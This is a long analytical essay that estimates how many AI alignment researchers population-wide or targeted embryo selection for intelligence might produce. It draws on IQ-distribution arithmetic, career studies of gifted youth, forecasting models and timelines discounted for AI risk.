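*Genetic Interventions*, a set of lecture slides by Bostrom, collects American polls from several decades. In 2004, 68% of respondents approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28% approved of doing so for strength or intelligence. Two other surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found 13% and 19%. But opinion on reproduction can change quickly, which gives supporters some hope. In 1969, 18% of Americans said they would use IVF if they were infertile. By 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, the figure was 53%.

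IVF is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it offered infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have, whereas selection offers fertile couples a few IQ points they will never be able to see. In the 2004 survey, women, who would undergo the procedure, were less favourable than men, and the wealthiest respondents, who could most easily pay, were less favourable than the poorest. Approving of selection in a survey is also much easier than going through it. Gwern doubts that simple embryo selection could ever reach more than about 10% of the American population. A visibly large gain might persuade more people, and so might making eggs from skin cells, which would spare women the operation.

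Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, although large effects could accumulate over several generations. They expected much larger effects from combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells. So 10% uptake in the first generation is near the top of what seems plausible for the existing method.

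### The arithmetic of the tail

If parents used enhancement for 10% of births in a country with 3.6 million births a year, about as many as the United States, each birth year would include 360,000 enhanced children. If their IQs would otherwise have followed the usual distribution, about 490 of them (0.135%) would have scored above 145 anyway.

If every child gains 5 points, the whole curve shifts to a mean of 105. The threshold of 145 is then 40 points above the mean instead of 45, and the share above it rises to about 0.38%, or roughly 1,380 children. Of these, 490 would have passed without help, so the plan adds about 890 people per birth year. If every child gains 15 points, the threshold is two SDs above the new mean, so about 2.3% of the children pass and the plan adds about 7,700.

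The effect is so large because a bell curve falls steeply in its tail. A gain of 5 points hardly changes an ordinary classroom, but it nearly triples the number of children above 145.

A targeted plan that enhances 100 children, all of whom pass the threshold, adds 100 people. The population-wide plan adds almost nine times as many with a gain of 5 points and 77 times as many with a gain of 15, although most of its children never come near the threshold. With the 5-point gain, it would match the targeted plan at an uptake of only about 1.1%, or 40,000 births, and would add about 250 people at an uptake of one birth in 36.

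Smaller gains change the comparison. With the 2.5-point gain that Karavani and colleagues calculated, 10% uptake adds about 340 people. With half a point, the middle of Gwern's estimates for real clinics in 2016, it adds about 56, and the targeted plan comes out ahead. The figure of 7,700 depends on a 15-point gain, which is twice what Gwern expects one round of selection ever to deliver and would require a method that does not exist yet.

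It would also be very hard for the targeted plan to get all 100 children over 145. If the children of average parents gained 45 points, they would average 145 and only half would pass. Suppose the foundation instead recruits parents whose children would average 120 without enhancement, then adds 40 points. The group would average 160, and with the usual spread about 84 of the 100 would pass. The table compares this group with the population-wide plan at four thresholds.

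| IQ threshold | Added by 5 points at 10% uptake | Added by 15 points at 10% uptake | Number above it among 100 children averaging 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 9,000 | 48,900 | 98 |
| 145 | 890 | 7,700 | 84 |
| 160 | 33 | 470 | 50 |
| 175 | 0.4 | 11 | 16 |

With a gain of 5 points, the population-wide plan loses its lead when the needed ability is between 145 and 160. With 15 points, it keeps the lead until a little below 175. At 190, six SDs above the ordinary mean, even the 15-point gain would produce only about one such person every ten years, while the foundation could expect two among its 100. So anyone who believes that alignment needs a handful of people far beyond von Neumann has good reason to prefer strongly enhancing a small group to giving everyone a modest gain.

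That preference depends on the two plans using different methods. If 360,000 children of average parents each gained 40 points, about 3,500 of them would pass even the 175 threshold, and the 100 would matter little by comparison. Strong enhancement favours the targeted plan only while it is too expensive, scarce or unappealing for most parents. It therefore matters a great deal whether the price falls within years of the first births or within generations.

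### What the sum takes for granted

The calculation treats the users as average parents, which they probably won't be. If the first customers are rich and highly educated, their children may average 110 without enhancement. A gain of 5 points would then add about 4,700 people above 145 instead of 890, because more of these children start out just below the threshold. The population-wide plan would therefore look better by this count, but it would be less open in practice, and more of the children would grow up in similar homes.

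The calculation also assumes that the standard deviation stays at 15 points. Embryo selection would narrow it slightly, because almost every family would have a child from the upper part of its own range. A fall from 15 to 14.5 would cut the figure from 890 to about 560. Such a small change has a large effect because the tail is steep, which is also why small gains look so productive.

The assumption hardest to check is that predictors work as well at the top of the range as in the middle. The volunteers whose data train a predictor are mostly people of ordinary ability, with very few above 145 and virtually none above 175. Researchers know that the causes differ at the bottom of the range. Siblings of people with severe intellectual disability have an average IQ near 100, which suggests that the disability came from something particular to the affected child, such as a rare mutation. Siblings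 of people with mild disability average about 85, which fits the ordinary family mix of genes and upbringing. At the top, the same common variants may simply keep adding up. But if exceptional ability depends partly on rare combinations that the predictor misses, selection would raise the average by the predicted amount but add fewer people above 145 than the curve implies. The error would grow with the threshold, so it would matter most for a plan that relies on strong enhancement to produce people at 175 or beyond.

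## Estimate how many of them would choose alignment work

The foundation needs five of its 20 children to be working on alignment at age 30, a career share of 25%. The country that offers enhancement through its health service needs a far smaller share, but its planners still need an estimate, and published proposals rarely include one.

The share of able people who would choose alignment work is easier to estimate in steps. An able person has to choose research over the other careers open to her, such as medicine, law and business, then choose AI as her field, and then prefer alignment to other AI work. She also has to stay, since someone who leaves after two years is unlikely to solve a problem this hard. (These steps leave out a few people, such as philosophers who come to alignment without working on AI first.) Suppose a quarter of able people enter research, one in 20 of those enters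 AI, one in ten of those picks alignment, and four-fifths of those stay. Each fraction seems reasonable, and multiplying them gives one able person in 1,000.

### What very able children went on to do

Much of the evidence on the first step comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow direct. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study began in 1971 and covers more than 5,000 talented young Americans in five groups. Four of the groups qualified at about 12 or 13 by taking the SAT, a university entrance test meant for pupils several years older.

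*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. Some four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These rates are far above the general population's, but most of the group did something else. Vanderbilt University's *a constellation of talent* (2015) mentions successful careers in business, health care, technology, engineering and education, and says both men and women were highly satisfied with their lives.

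The study's most selective group is closer to the people enhancement is meant to produce. These children scored in the top 0.01% for their age, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156 if the scores follow a bell curve. Of the 334 who answered a survey at 50, about 11% had tenure at a research university and about 24% had published in the physical sciences, mathematics, technology or engineering. Research careers therefore seem to become more common as ability rises, which favours strong enhancement, although about three-quarters of even this group had published nothing in those fields.

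Interests account for much of the difference. About 28% of the men and 8.5% of the women had published in these fields, compared with 7% of the men and 21% of the women in the life sciences and related subjects. The balance between abilities also matters, because people whose verbal reasoning is clearly better than their mathematics tend to work outside science, even when their mathematics is superb. An IQ score adds the two together, so a plan that raises IQ doesn't determine which will be a child's stronger ability.

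The 525 people in Lubinski and Benbow's fifth group had already chosen science or engineering when they joined the study. They were in their mid-twenties and studying for doctorates at leading American departments. By 50, they had done about as well in their careers as the children from the top 0.01%, but about 74% of them had published in science or engineering, three times the rate of the other group. Enhanced children are in the position of the 12-year-olds, whom the researchers picked for ability alone. These figures cover only the roughly 70% who replied.

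A maths contest selects for interest as well as ability, so it should give a higher figure. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. By matching names to databases of doctorates and publications, they found that about 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics. They also searched online for the jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Among those from rich countries, about 26% worked in university mathematics, 11% elsewhere in universities and 19% in industry. Most of the rest had no online profile.

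Ability mattered even within this group. Each extra point in the contest, out of 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. By that estimate, a participant with a perfect score had a roughly even chance of earning one. But a high score also reflects how much a teenager enjoys mathematics and how long she has practised.

The foundation's 25% figure looks ambitious compared with these results. Its children would have to take up alignment about as often as Olympiad participants take up mathematics, which is a much larger field with jobs in every country. The Olympiad participants had also shown an interest in mathematics before they entered the sample.

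### When ability rises and nobody has a career in mind

Salt iodization is the closest historical parallel to a population-wide plan. A shortage of iodine before birth harms the developing brain, and in the early twentieth century parts of the United States had very little iodine in their soil and water. Producers began adding it to table salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Few of the families who bought the salt were thinking about intelligence, and none about a particular career.

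James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born just before and just after the introduction of iodized salt, in places that had been rich or poor in iodine. Because they had no IQ scores for these men, they used military records from the Second World War, when the army sent recruits with higher test scores to the Air Forces more often than to the Ground Forces. They estimated from the change in those assignments that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population.

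Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues used a similar comparison to study earnings and employment. Income rose by 11%, and the share of people in the labour force rose by 0.68 percentage points, largely because of changes among young women. So the extra ability went into whatever ordinary work employers were paying for. Neither result measures how many additional people became scientists, which is the number a planner would want.

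The shift towards the Air Forces is the clearest change in occupation, but it is poor evidence about free choice because the army made the assignments. It had posts that needed able people and a way to find them. Iodine also mostly repaired a deficiency, while embryo selection would add to the ability of healthy children, so the effect on careers could differ. The rise in ability did not create a new profession, and a planner should not expect smarter people to fill alignment posts unless someone has set up and paid for those posts.

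### From research to alignment

This estimate depends heavily on when people start their careers. Stanford University's AI Index reported that about one in five people who earned American doctorates in computer science in 2020 specialised in AI and machine learning. Computer science accounted for roughly one in 25 American doctorates, so somewhat under 1% of new PhDs were AI specialists. The share must be higher now, after the chatbot boom, and 5% would be a generous guess.

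The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of research articles on AI concerned safety. Its definition of safety is broader than alignment and includes making ordinary systems more reliable. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several reasons why the alignment share is low. AI capabilities research offers more money and status, and it suits people who like ambitious technical puzzles. It also offers many experiments that usually show quickly whether an idea worked, while an alignment researcher may spend years unsure whether she has made any progress. Benson-Tilsen adds that companies may try especially hard to recruit enhanced people, and that children who hear warnings about AI while they watch its builders get rich may well choose to build AI for the money. He presents these as possible dangers, not predictions, but similar pressures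 already exist.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors for about ten weeks, has the most useful figures on who stays. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, reported on alumni who had finished before that year. His team checked the LinkedIn pages and personal websites of 242 of the 292. About 80% were still working on AI safety, 10% worked on AI capabilities, 2% were studying something else, and 8% had moved to other jobs such as teaching or software engineering.

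This is good retention, but MATS only admits people who have applied to work on AI safety, and it turns most of them away. Few of the former participants had finished the program more than three years earlier. If they had typically finished two years earlier and people kept leaving at the same rate, only a third would remain after ten years. The share is probably higher than that because people usually settle into a field, but 80% is too hopeful for a whole career.

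| Step | Evidence | Rough share today |
|---|---|---|
| Enters research in science or engineering | Children in the top 0.01%, surveyed at 50 | 24% |
| Enters AI | New American doctorates around 2020, and a generous guess for today | 1% to 5% |
| Chooses alignment | Share of AI articles that concern safety | 2% |
| Stays | MATS alumni after a few years | 80% |

Together these fractions give a career share between one in 26,000 and one in 5,000. The four fractions come from different groups of people, and nobody has followed a single group through every step, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two middle steps reduce the share the most. Raising retention from 80% to 100% would increase the share by a quarter, whereas doubling the number of AI researchers who prefer alignment would double it.

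### The share of able people working on alignment now

A second estimate comes from a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The commenter put the number of people with an IQ above 145 at about 11 million, and wrote that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI, and that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was not either.

The figure of 11 million comes from applying a bell curve with a mean of 100 to everyone on Earth. Another participant objected that researchers set that mean in the richest and healthiest countries, and that a worldwide mean of 90 might be closer. The first reader then asked several AI systems to recalculate the figure. A mean of 90 gave only a million people, while separate estimates for different countries and regions gave between six and seven million. The country and regional estimates deserve little confidence because the people tested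 in a country are often unrepresentative. In China, for example, many may come from Beijing and Shanghai.

For the numerator, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 people in technical AI safety research and about 500 in related work such as policy. If all 600 technical researchers have an IQ above 145, which is unlikely, and 6.5 million people do worldwide, the share is about one in 11,000, or about one in 6,000 with the other 500 included. Counting only the technical researchers, the share is one in 18,000 with the original figure of 11 million and one in 1,700 with one million. The estimate from the four steps is similar, which is mildly reassuring, although both describe the same small field at about the same time.

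The reader concluded that good judgement about what matters most must have little to do with intelligence. Ten years ago one could say that able people had never thought about AI, but by now they have had the chance. If so, more intelligent people would not help much, and might create new problems faster than anyone could deal with them. A reply in the same discussion suggested that such judgement takes high ability together with other traits that nobody has identified. On that view, enhancement would help people who already have those traits, and would help everyone else only a little.

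We can't decide between them from the headcount, because it doesn't separate people who considered alignment and turned it down from people who have never met anyone who works on it. Many of the 6.5 million are children or pensioners, and many of the others had established careers before the field existed. A 55-year-old surgeon who stays a surgeon has not really rejected alignment. Money also limits the count, since a field with 600 paid posts will employ about 600 people even if 6,000 would like to join.

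Counting newcomers avoids part of this problem. McAleese had earlier estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022, so the field grew by about 100 people a year until 2025. If 6.5 million able people are spread evenly across 75 one-year age groups, about 87,000 of them reach the usual age for starting a career each year. The field therefore gains about one newcomer for every 900 of them. This share is too high, because some newcomers were older people changing jobs and some have IQs below 145, but it is more than ten times the share from the headcount.

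Neither number is a forecast for people choosing careers in the 2050s. Both plans assume that governments will have stopped the race to superintelligence by then. That could make alignment the most admired problem in science, with a department in every university, or it could make the danger feel remote. A planner can reasonably use one in 10,000 as a low estimate and one in 1,000 as a middle one. One in 100 would be very high. Only about four in 100 of the top 1% in mathematics hold tenure at a major research university in any subject, so alignment would have to attract a quarter as many of these people as all those posts combined.

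### What raises the share without removing the choice

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues provide the best evidence that exposure matters. They linked patents to tax records to see where 1.2 million inventors came from. As Agarwal and Gaule report, children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. Differences in early ability explain only part of this. Poor children with excellent maths scores at about age eight were no more likely to become inventors than rich children with below-average scores.

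The details suggest that children copy what they see. Those who grew up near many inventors in one technology tended to patent in that same technology, not just to invent more. Girls became more likely to invent in a field if women around them did, but male inventors had no such effect. Good schools or rich parents alone can't easily explain so specific a pattern. A child who has met an alignment researcher may therefore be much more likely to become one, although inventing is a far broader career and nobody has repeated the study for alignment.

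Exposure probably matters less for teenagers whose talent someone has already noticed. Olympiad participants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than participants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule point out that this large gap is about a tenth the size of the one between rich and poor American children. Teenagers who reach an international contest have already overcome many obstacles. Those who never reach one have more to gain from exposure, and a population-wide plan would produce many such children in families where nobody does research.

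Choosing alignment work also requires a paid post. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish why participants from poorer countries left mathematics, but they mention weak universities and better-paid work elsewhere as possible reasons, and they propose fellowships as an inexpensive remedy. Richard Freeman and colleagues studied half a century of applications for the US government's graduate fellowships in science and found that when the fellowship paid more relative to other work, more people applied and the average ability of the winners rose.

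The influence of peers is less predictable. Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier studied students at Harvard Business School, which assigns them to classes more or less at random. Students with more former entrepreneurs among their classmates were less likely to start a company, and the whole difference came from fewer failed companies. Apparently the former entrepreneurs talked their classmates out of bad ideas. Alignment researchers who know how little progress the field has made might likewise discourage a classmate, and she might be right to listen. When peers persuade one another, their choices also become correlated, which matters most for a small group.

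These influences are compatible with free career choice if the people who use them are honest and accept refusals. A summer school on alignment, for example, should treat a pupil who chooses marine biology as warmly as the others. Enthusiastic parents may find this difficult, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that people who enhance their children may be especially inclined to enlist them in their own causes. A child who knows why she was enhanced may also see herself differently and feel obligated even if nobody has said she is. A foundation that wanted to respect her choice would have to tell her that she owes it nothing, and act accordingly if she leaves.

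### Choosing embryos for motivation

Some supporters of enhancement want to act before birth to influence the share of people who choose alignment work. They observe that many clever people now work on making AI more powerful. They suggest looking for the personality traits that lead someone to work productively on alignment instead, such as taking abstract ideas seriously, planning for the long term and wanting to help others. Benson-Tilsen's list of what alignment takes beyond IQ includes patience, humility about one's ideas and the ability to stay level-headed when thinking about frightening things.

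The definition of free career choice doesn't rule this out, because an inclination is neither a contract nor a threat. Every child already has inclinations she didn't choose, some of them inherited. A patient and curious girl can still choose another career, such as playing the violin, in which patience is also useful.

But Habermas's objection is stronger here than it is for intelligence. People feel that their tastes are their own, and if a girl learns that someone gave her a taste to make her want a particular job, she may reasonably wonder whether her career was her own choice. Benson-Tilsen also sees a risk of coercion in letting people influence such traits.

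One test of whether selecting for a trait is acceptable is whether parents who had never heard of AI would want it for the child's own sake. Many would want kindness, patience and curiosity, which are useful in nearly any life, but few would want a lasting dread of distant catastrophes or an indifference to money, though both might make the child more likely to choose alignment work. Selecting for those two would sacrifice some of the child's interests to the planner's. A clinic that selected for any of these traits without telling the parents would be deceiving them, and a charity that paid only for embryos with the right personality would be buying influence over the child's character.

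Selecting embryos for personality is unlikely to work well in any case. Twin studies attribute roughly 40% of the differences in personality to genes, but researchers have found few of the variants involved. Suppose a genetic score for curiosity correlated at 0.1 with the actual trait within families, compared with the 0.45 assumed earlier for IQ. Choosing the best of five embryos would then raise curiosity by about 0.08 standard deviations, too little for a parent to notice.

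A tiny shift in an average can have a large effect in the tail, as it does with IQ. Suppose that people's inclination towards alignment work follows a bell curve and only the most inclined one in 10,000 take it up. If selection could raise that inclination directly by 0.08 of a standard deviation, the share would grow by more than a third. But curiosity is only one part of the inclination. If selection raises curiosity by that amount instead, and the correlation between the two is 0.2, the share would grow by only 6% or 7%.

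Parents would have to give up some of the gain in IQ for that small improvement, because the embryo with the highest predicted curiosity is seldom the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Curiosity would also lead more children into other fields, such as AI capabilities research and astronomy. No one has a genetic score for preferring alignment to those fields, and it would be difficult to build one from the DNA of a few hundred researchers.

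### People who are already able enough

Most of the methods that respect free choice would work just as well on people alive now. In the country with 3.6 million births a year, about 4,860 children in each birth year would have an IQ above 145 without enhancement. A gain of 5 points at 10% uptake would add 890 people, or 18%. If the career share is one in 11,000, raising it to one in 9,300 would have the same effect on the number of alignment researchers. A gain of 15 points at the same uptake would bring the total to about 12,560, and matching that would require a career share about 2.6 times the present one. McAleese's figures suggest that the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025 without any enhancement.

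The costs also seem to favour recruiting from the existing population. If IVF and testing cost $20,000 a birth, the low end of American prices, 360,000 births would cost $7.2 billion a year. The same money would pay 24,000 researchers $300,000 each. Fellowships, summer schools and salaries can also take effect within a year or two, while an embryo needs at least two decades to become a researcher.

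Supporters of a population-wide plan can reply that this comparison counts enhancement as an alignment expense, although parents and health services would pay for it anyway because they want healthy and capable children. A donor who cares about alignment might need to fund only some research or a campaign to change the law. A country can also combine enhancement with recruitment. Recruitment is a cheaper way to get the first few hundred researchers, but it also makes a population-wide plan more productive. If better recruitment doubled the share of people who choose alignment work, including among enhanced people, each additional able person would be worth twice as much to alignment.

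These estimates depend on the threshold of 145. At 175, the bell curve implies at most a couple of thousand suitable people worldwide, and even if one in ten of them agreed to work on alignment, the field would gain about 200. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen all believe that today's most able people fall short, so a cheap way to recruit more of them would not resolve their main worry. It would still help test their view, because if a few hundred more of the most able mathematicians and computer scientists worked on alignment for several years and made no progress, that would be better evidence for it than anyone has now.

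## Calculate the yield of each plan and when it arrives

A planner can multiply the head counts by the career shares to get each plan's yield for one birth year. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, did a similar calculation in 2008 for a different purpose. It is a useful model, but some of its mistakes are easy to repeat.

### The Uncertain Future

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application for forecasting when someone would invent human-level AI (The Uncertain Future, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*). They had built most of it the summer before, according to the Singularity Institute's short description of the software, *Uncertain Future*. They thought people who write about the future put too much faith in single, vivid stories, so they divided the forecast into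 separate questions, and users answered each one with a range of probabilities.

One group of questions dealt with methods that make scientists smarter, chiefly iterated embryo selection. Users estimated how many of the enhanced children conceived each year would become research scientists. The questionnaire told them that about 5 in every 1,000 children worldwide become researchers, and about 20 in 1,000 in countries like the United States. With 135 million births a year, the worldwide rate implies 675,000 future researchers, but the questionnaire gave the total as roughly seven million, about ten times that number. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that people's guesses drift towards numbers they have just seen, so this error can skew users' estimates.

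The answers are also easy to misread, because users entered a power of ten instead of a number of children. The preset for a doubling of scientists' productivity confirms this, since it is 0.301, the base-ten logarithm of 2. The optimistic presets start at 1, which means 10 children a year, and reach 5.2 after fifty years, which means about 160,000 a year. One of them has a range of 18,000 to 1.4 million for that fifty-year figure. Because the logarithm rises in a straight line, the optimistic figure after 25 years is only about 1,300 a year. The preset for people who expect bans or public hostility stays at about 10 children a year.

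*A9 Math*, the technical explanation, describes how the software turned these answers into faster research. Written as a formula, it comes to:

research years per calendar year = A × (100,000 + sum of B × E) ÷ 100,000

B is the number of enhanced future scientists conceived in one year, and E is the number of ordinary scientists each one equals. The sum covers every birth year at least 20 years in the past, because the model counts nobody under 20. The 100,000 is an assumed base of unenhanced researchers, and A is a multiplier for other methods, such as drugs and implants. Suppose the enhanced scientists from ten birth years have reached 20, with 10,000 from each year, and each does the work of two ordinary scientists. They add the equivalent of 200,000 researchers to the base of 100,000, so if A is 1, each calendar year produces as much research as the base alone would in three years.

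The Uncertain Future treated the extra research from enhancement as shortening the wait for human-level AI, "as though time were running faster", and had no separate measure of progress on making AI safe. Someone who fears AI would see the shorter wait as a drawback of enhancement.

The calculation also ignores which field each scientist chooses. Users counted enhanced scientists of every kind, and the software added them all to a base of 100,000. That base can't be all the world's scientists, because the questionnaire's rate implies several times that many from each birth year alone. If the base is AI researchers, the model counts enhanced scientists in other fields, such as botany, as AI researchers too, and greatly overestimates the speed-up.

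### The yield for one birth year

With the choice of field put back in, the formula for either plan is:

yield = additional people above the threshold × career share × weight for ability

The weight expresses how much one person contributes compared with somebody who only just passes the threshold. If it is 1 for everyone, the earlier head counts and a range of career shares give these yields:

| Additional people above an IQ of 145 | 1 in 5,000 choose alignment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
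|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 (15 points at 10% uptake) | 1.5 | 7.7 | 77 |
| 890 (5 points at 10% uptake) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 (targeted plan) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

At the middle share, a country that selected embryos for 360,000 births a year and gained 5 points per child would get about one extra alignment researcher per birth year. The yield in the bottom row is even smaller, so a foundation's targeted plan to enhance 100 children makes sense only if they choose alignment far more often than other people of the same ability.

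How much more often follows from the head counts. The targeted plan matches the other when

share needed in the group = ordinary share × (people added by the population-wide plan ÷ people in the group)

The 7,700 are 77 times as many as the group of 100, so if 1 in 1,000 of the 7,700 choose alignment, 7.7% of the group must choose it to match them. Only 0.9% must choose it to match the 890. The foundation's target of 25% would exceed both percentages. But if alignment became attractive enough that 1 in 100 able people chose it, the group would need 77% to match the 7,700 and 8.9% to match the 890.

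The 0.9% looks easy to reach with children who grow up hearing about the problem from people who care about it. The 7.7% is harder to judge. Olympiad participants earned doctorates in mathematics at almost three times that rate, but they had chosen mathematics themselves. A planner who expects the foundation's school to do as well is guessing about the effects of upbringing, on which no one has data.

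Two corrections make it harder for the targeted group to match the population-wide plans. In the more realistic version of the targeted plan, whose children average 160, only 84 of the 100 pass the threshold, so the shares needed rise to 9.2% and 1.1%. The second, larger correction is that the population-wide figures cover a single birth year, while a health service would keep enhancing children in later years. Over ten birth years at full uptake, the 15-point plan adds 77 researchers and the 5-point plan about nine. A foundation that enhances one group of 100 and stops would then need 77% or 9% of them to become researchers, even if all 100 passed the threshold. If it enhances another 100 every year, the original break-even shares hold.

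Uncertainty about the career share also raises the average yield of the population-wide plan. The Uncertain Future used log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a scale of powers of ten, because multiplying many independent uncertain factors produces that shape, and a career share is a product of such factors. Suppose a planner thinks 1 in 1,000 is as likely to be too high as too low, and allows a 5% chance that the true share is below 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 100. On a log-normal curve, the average share is then about 1 in 375, because the few cases in which alignment becomes a popular career pull the average up. The average yield therefore rises from 7.7 to about 21 for the larger plan and from 0.9 to 2.4 for the smaller. In most cases, though, the country would get fewer researchers than the average.

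### What exceptional ability is worth

Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen would not accept a weight of 1 for everyone, since they think the most able people can do what nobody else can. It is very hard to say how much more such people contribute. In the presets for The Uncertain Future, fifty years after genome sequencing becomes cheap, one enhanced scientist equals about 1.3 ordinary scientists on the most sceptical view and 100 on the most optimistic.

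The optimistic figure draws on an earlier report about the careers of the top 0.01% in Lubinski and Benbow's study. The participants' record is impressive for people chosen by one test before age 13, but it gives no reason to think that any of them did the work of a hundred scientists. The sceptical preset reflects the view that extra ability hardly matters above a certain level. That view fits poorly with the Olympiad results, where ability still mattered among the world's best young mathematicians.

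To simplify the calculation, suppose each 15 IQ points above the threshold of 145 multiplies a person's contribution by the same factor. Enhanced people who pass the threshold under the population-wide plan average about 150, because most only just pass. Those who pass in the foundation's group average about 164.

If 15 points double a person's contribution, the share the group needs falls by about half, from 9.2% to 4.3% against the 15-point plan and from 1.1% to 0.5% against the 5-point plan. These figures also credit the population-wide plan for raising the ability of people who would have passed anyway. If 15 points multiply the contribution by ten, the group needs 0.2% against the 15-point plan and 0.02% against the 5-point plan. Since 0.02% is about a fifth of the ordinary share of 1 in 1,000, the foundation would beat the 5-point plan even if its children cared less about alignment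 than other able people do.

That last result is less reassuring for the foundation than it looks. With a factor of ten, about half of the group's total weight belongs to children with an IQ above 195, and a group of 100 would contain about one such child. The average is high because that child might count for more than all the others combined, but she may choose a different career. Using a factor of ten also means applying the rule at IQs that no test can measure and where nobody knows whether the genetic predictions hold.

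### From the first birth to the first researcher

Embryo selection can begin sooner, because clinics already sell it. A country that changed its laws and budgets at once could have the first births in 2027. Strong enhancement needs further advances in biology, and forecasts of when they will arrive have been poor. The Uncertain Future cites a 2008 report in which the Hinxton Group, a panel of independent experts, predicted that scientists would make sperm and eggs from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. The forecasts quoted earlier put the first birth from such cells in the 2030s, and iterated selection would take longer. Assuming a first strongly enhanced birth in 2037 is therefore optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on their If Anyone Builds It page that narrow AI systems for biotechnology might speed up the work.

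No such system would make the children grow up faster. In the *New cause area* discussion of March 2026, a critic allowed 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child could become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen preferred 15 to 20, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. That comparison is fair for children at von Neumann's level, but someone who only just passes 145 will more often need a degree and some years of practice. The foundation planned to count its researchers at age 30. The dates below assume that people start at 25.

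The population-wide plan takes longer to produce researchers because parents take time to adopt anything new. Suppose uptake rises evenly from 0.5% of births in the first year to 10% in the twentieth, and stays there. At a career share of 1 in 1,000, the 5-point plan's first birth year yields about a twentieth of a researcher. The next table shows the total number of researchers who have started work by a given year. Its figures for the targeted plan assume one group of 100, of whom 84 pass the threshold and one in ten of those choose alignment.

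| Plan | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, open to all, births from 2027 | 0 | 2 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 15 points, open to all, births from 2037 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 73 |
| 100 strongly enhanced children, all born in 2037 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The existing method produces the most researchers in the 2050s, but only two. By 2070 the foundation's group has caught up with it, and the 15-point plan has overtaken both despite its slow start. After that, the foundation's total stops growing unless it enhances more children, while the other two plans gain researchers every year.

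These totals rest on the large assumption that researchers are interchangeable. *A9 Math* takes this furthest, counting a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. That may be roughly true for checking software or running experiments, but it is false for a problem in which each discovery depends on the one before. On such a problem, seventy people may be little faster than eight, and the date the first good researchers start matters more than the total.

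Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), based his own estimate on that second picture. *The benefit of intervening sooner* assumes that amplified people can contribute nothing for the first 20 years after a method exists. They must then work through ten successive stages of inquiry, averaging two years each. A solution therefore comes about 40 years after the method, and adding researchers does not make it come sooner. If a method for strong enhancement arrived in 2036, the solution would typically come in 2076.

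Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, which is why critics of reprogenetics often recommend it. In 2026 Benson-Tilsen argued that it might still not be faster, because each trial of an adult method would take months or years and produce a single result. He expects the research alone to take decades unless someone funds an enormous programme, which he says he would probably join.

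### Whether the danger will wait

A researcher who starts in 2062 can't help if superintelligence killed everyone in 2040. We therefore have to multiply each year's yield by the chance that it still matters, which is roughly the chance that nobody has built an unsafe superintelligence by that year.

The simplest way to put numbers on this is to assume the same risk every year, as tsvibt does. If the risk is 5% a year, the chance that superintelligence has not arrived after t years is 0.95^t, which falls to about half in 14 years. At 10% a year, it falls to half in under seven years, which fits the forecast of someone who expects superintelligence by the early 2030s. A risk of 1% a year could describe a world in which governments have stopped the race and mostly keep to the agreement. The table applies these risks, counted from 2026, to everyone who would start work by 2080.

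| Plan | No risk | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, open to all | 17 | 11 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 15 points, open to all | 73 | 45 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 strongly enhanced children | 8.4 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The plans rank in the same order in every column, but whether any of them is worth having for the sake of alignment depends on the column. At 10% a year, a national programme that enhanced hundreds of thousands of children every year would produce half a researcher in time, on average, even assuming a gain of 15 points, which no existing method provides.

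Risk narrows the gap between the plans because it cuts off the later birth years that the population-wide plan depends on. At a risk of 1% a year, the foundation's group would need a career share of 77% to match the 15-point plan. At 5% it would need 48%, and at 10%, 28%. So the less time someone thinks is left, the better a small group compares with open access, though both compare worse with anything that works sooner.

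Slow uptake greatly reduces the yield of the population-wide plan. If 10% of parents used the 5-point method from the first year, its total at a risk of 5% a year would be 3.6 researchers instead of 2.0. For the 15-point method, instant uptake would raise the total from 6.4 to about 15. A campaign that persuades parents ten years sooner could therefore raise the yield as much as a considerable improvement in the genetics. But it would have to persuade them honestly, and surveys of public opinion suggest that this would be difficult.

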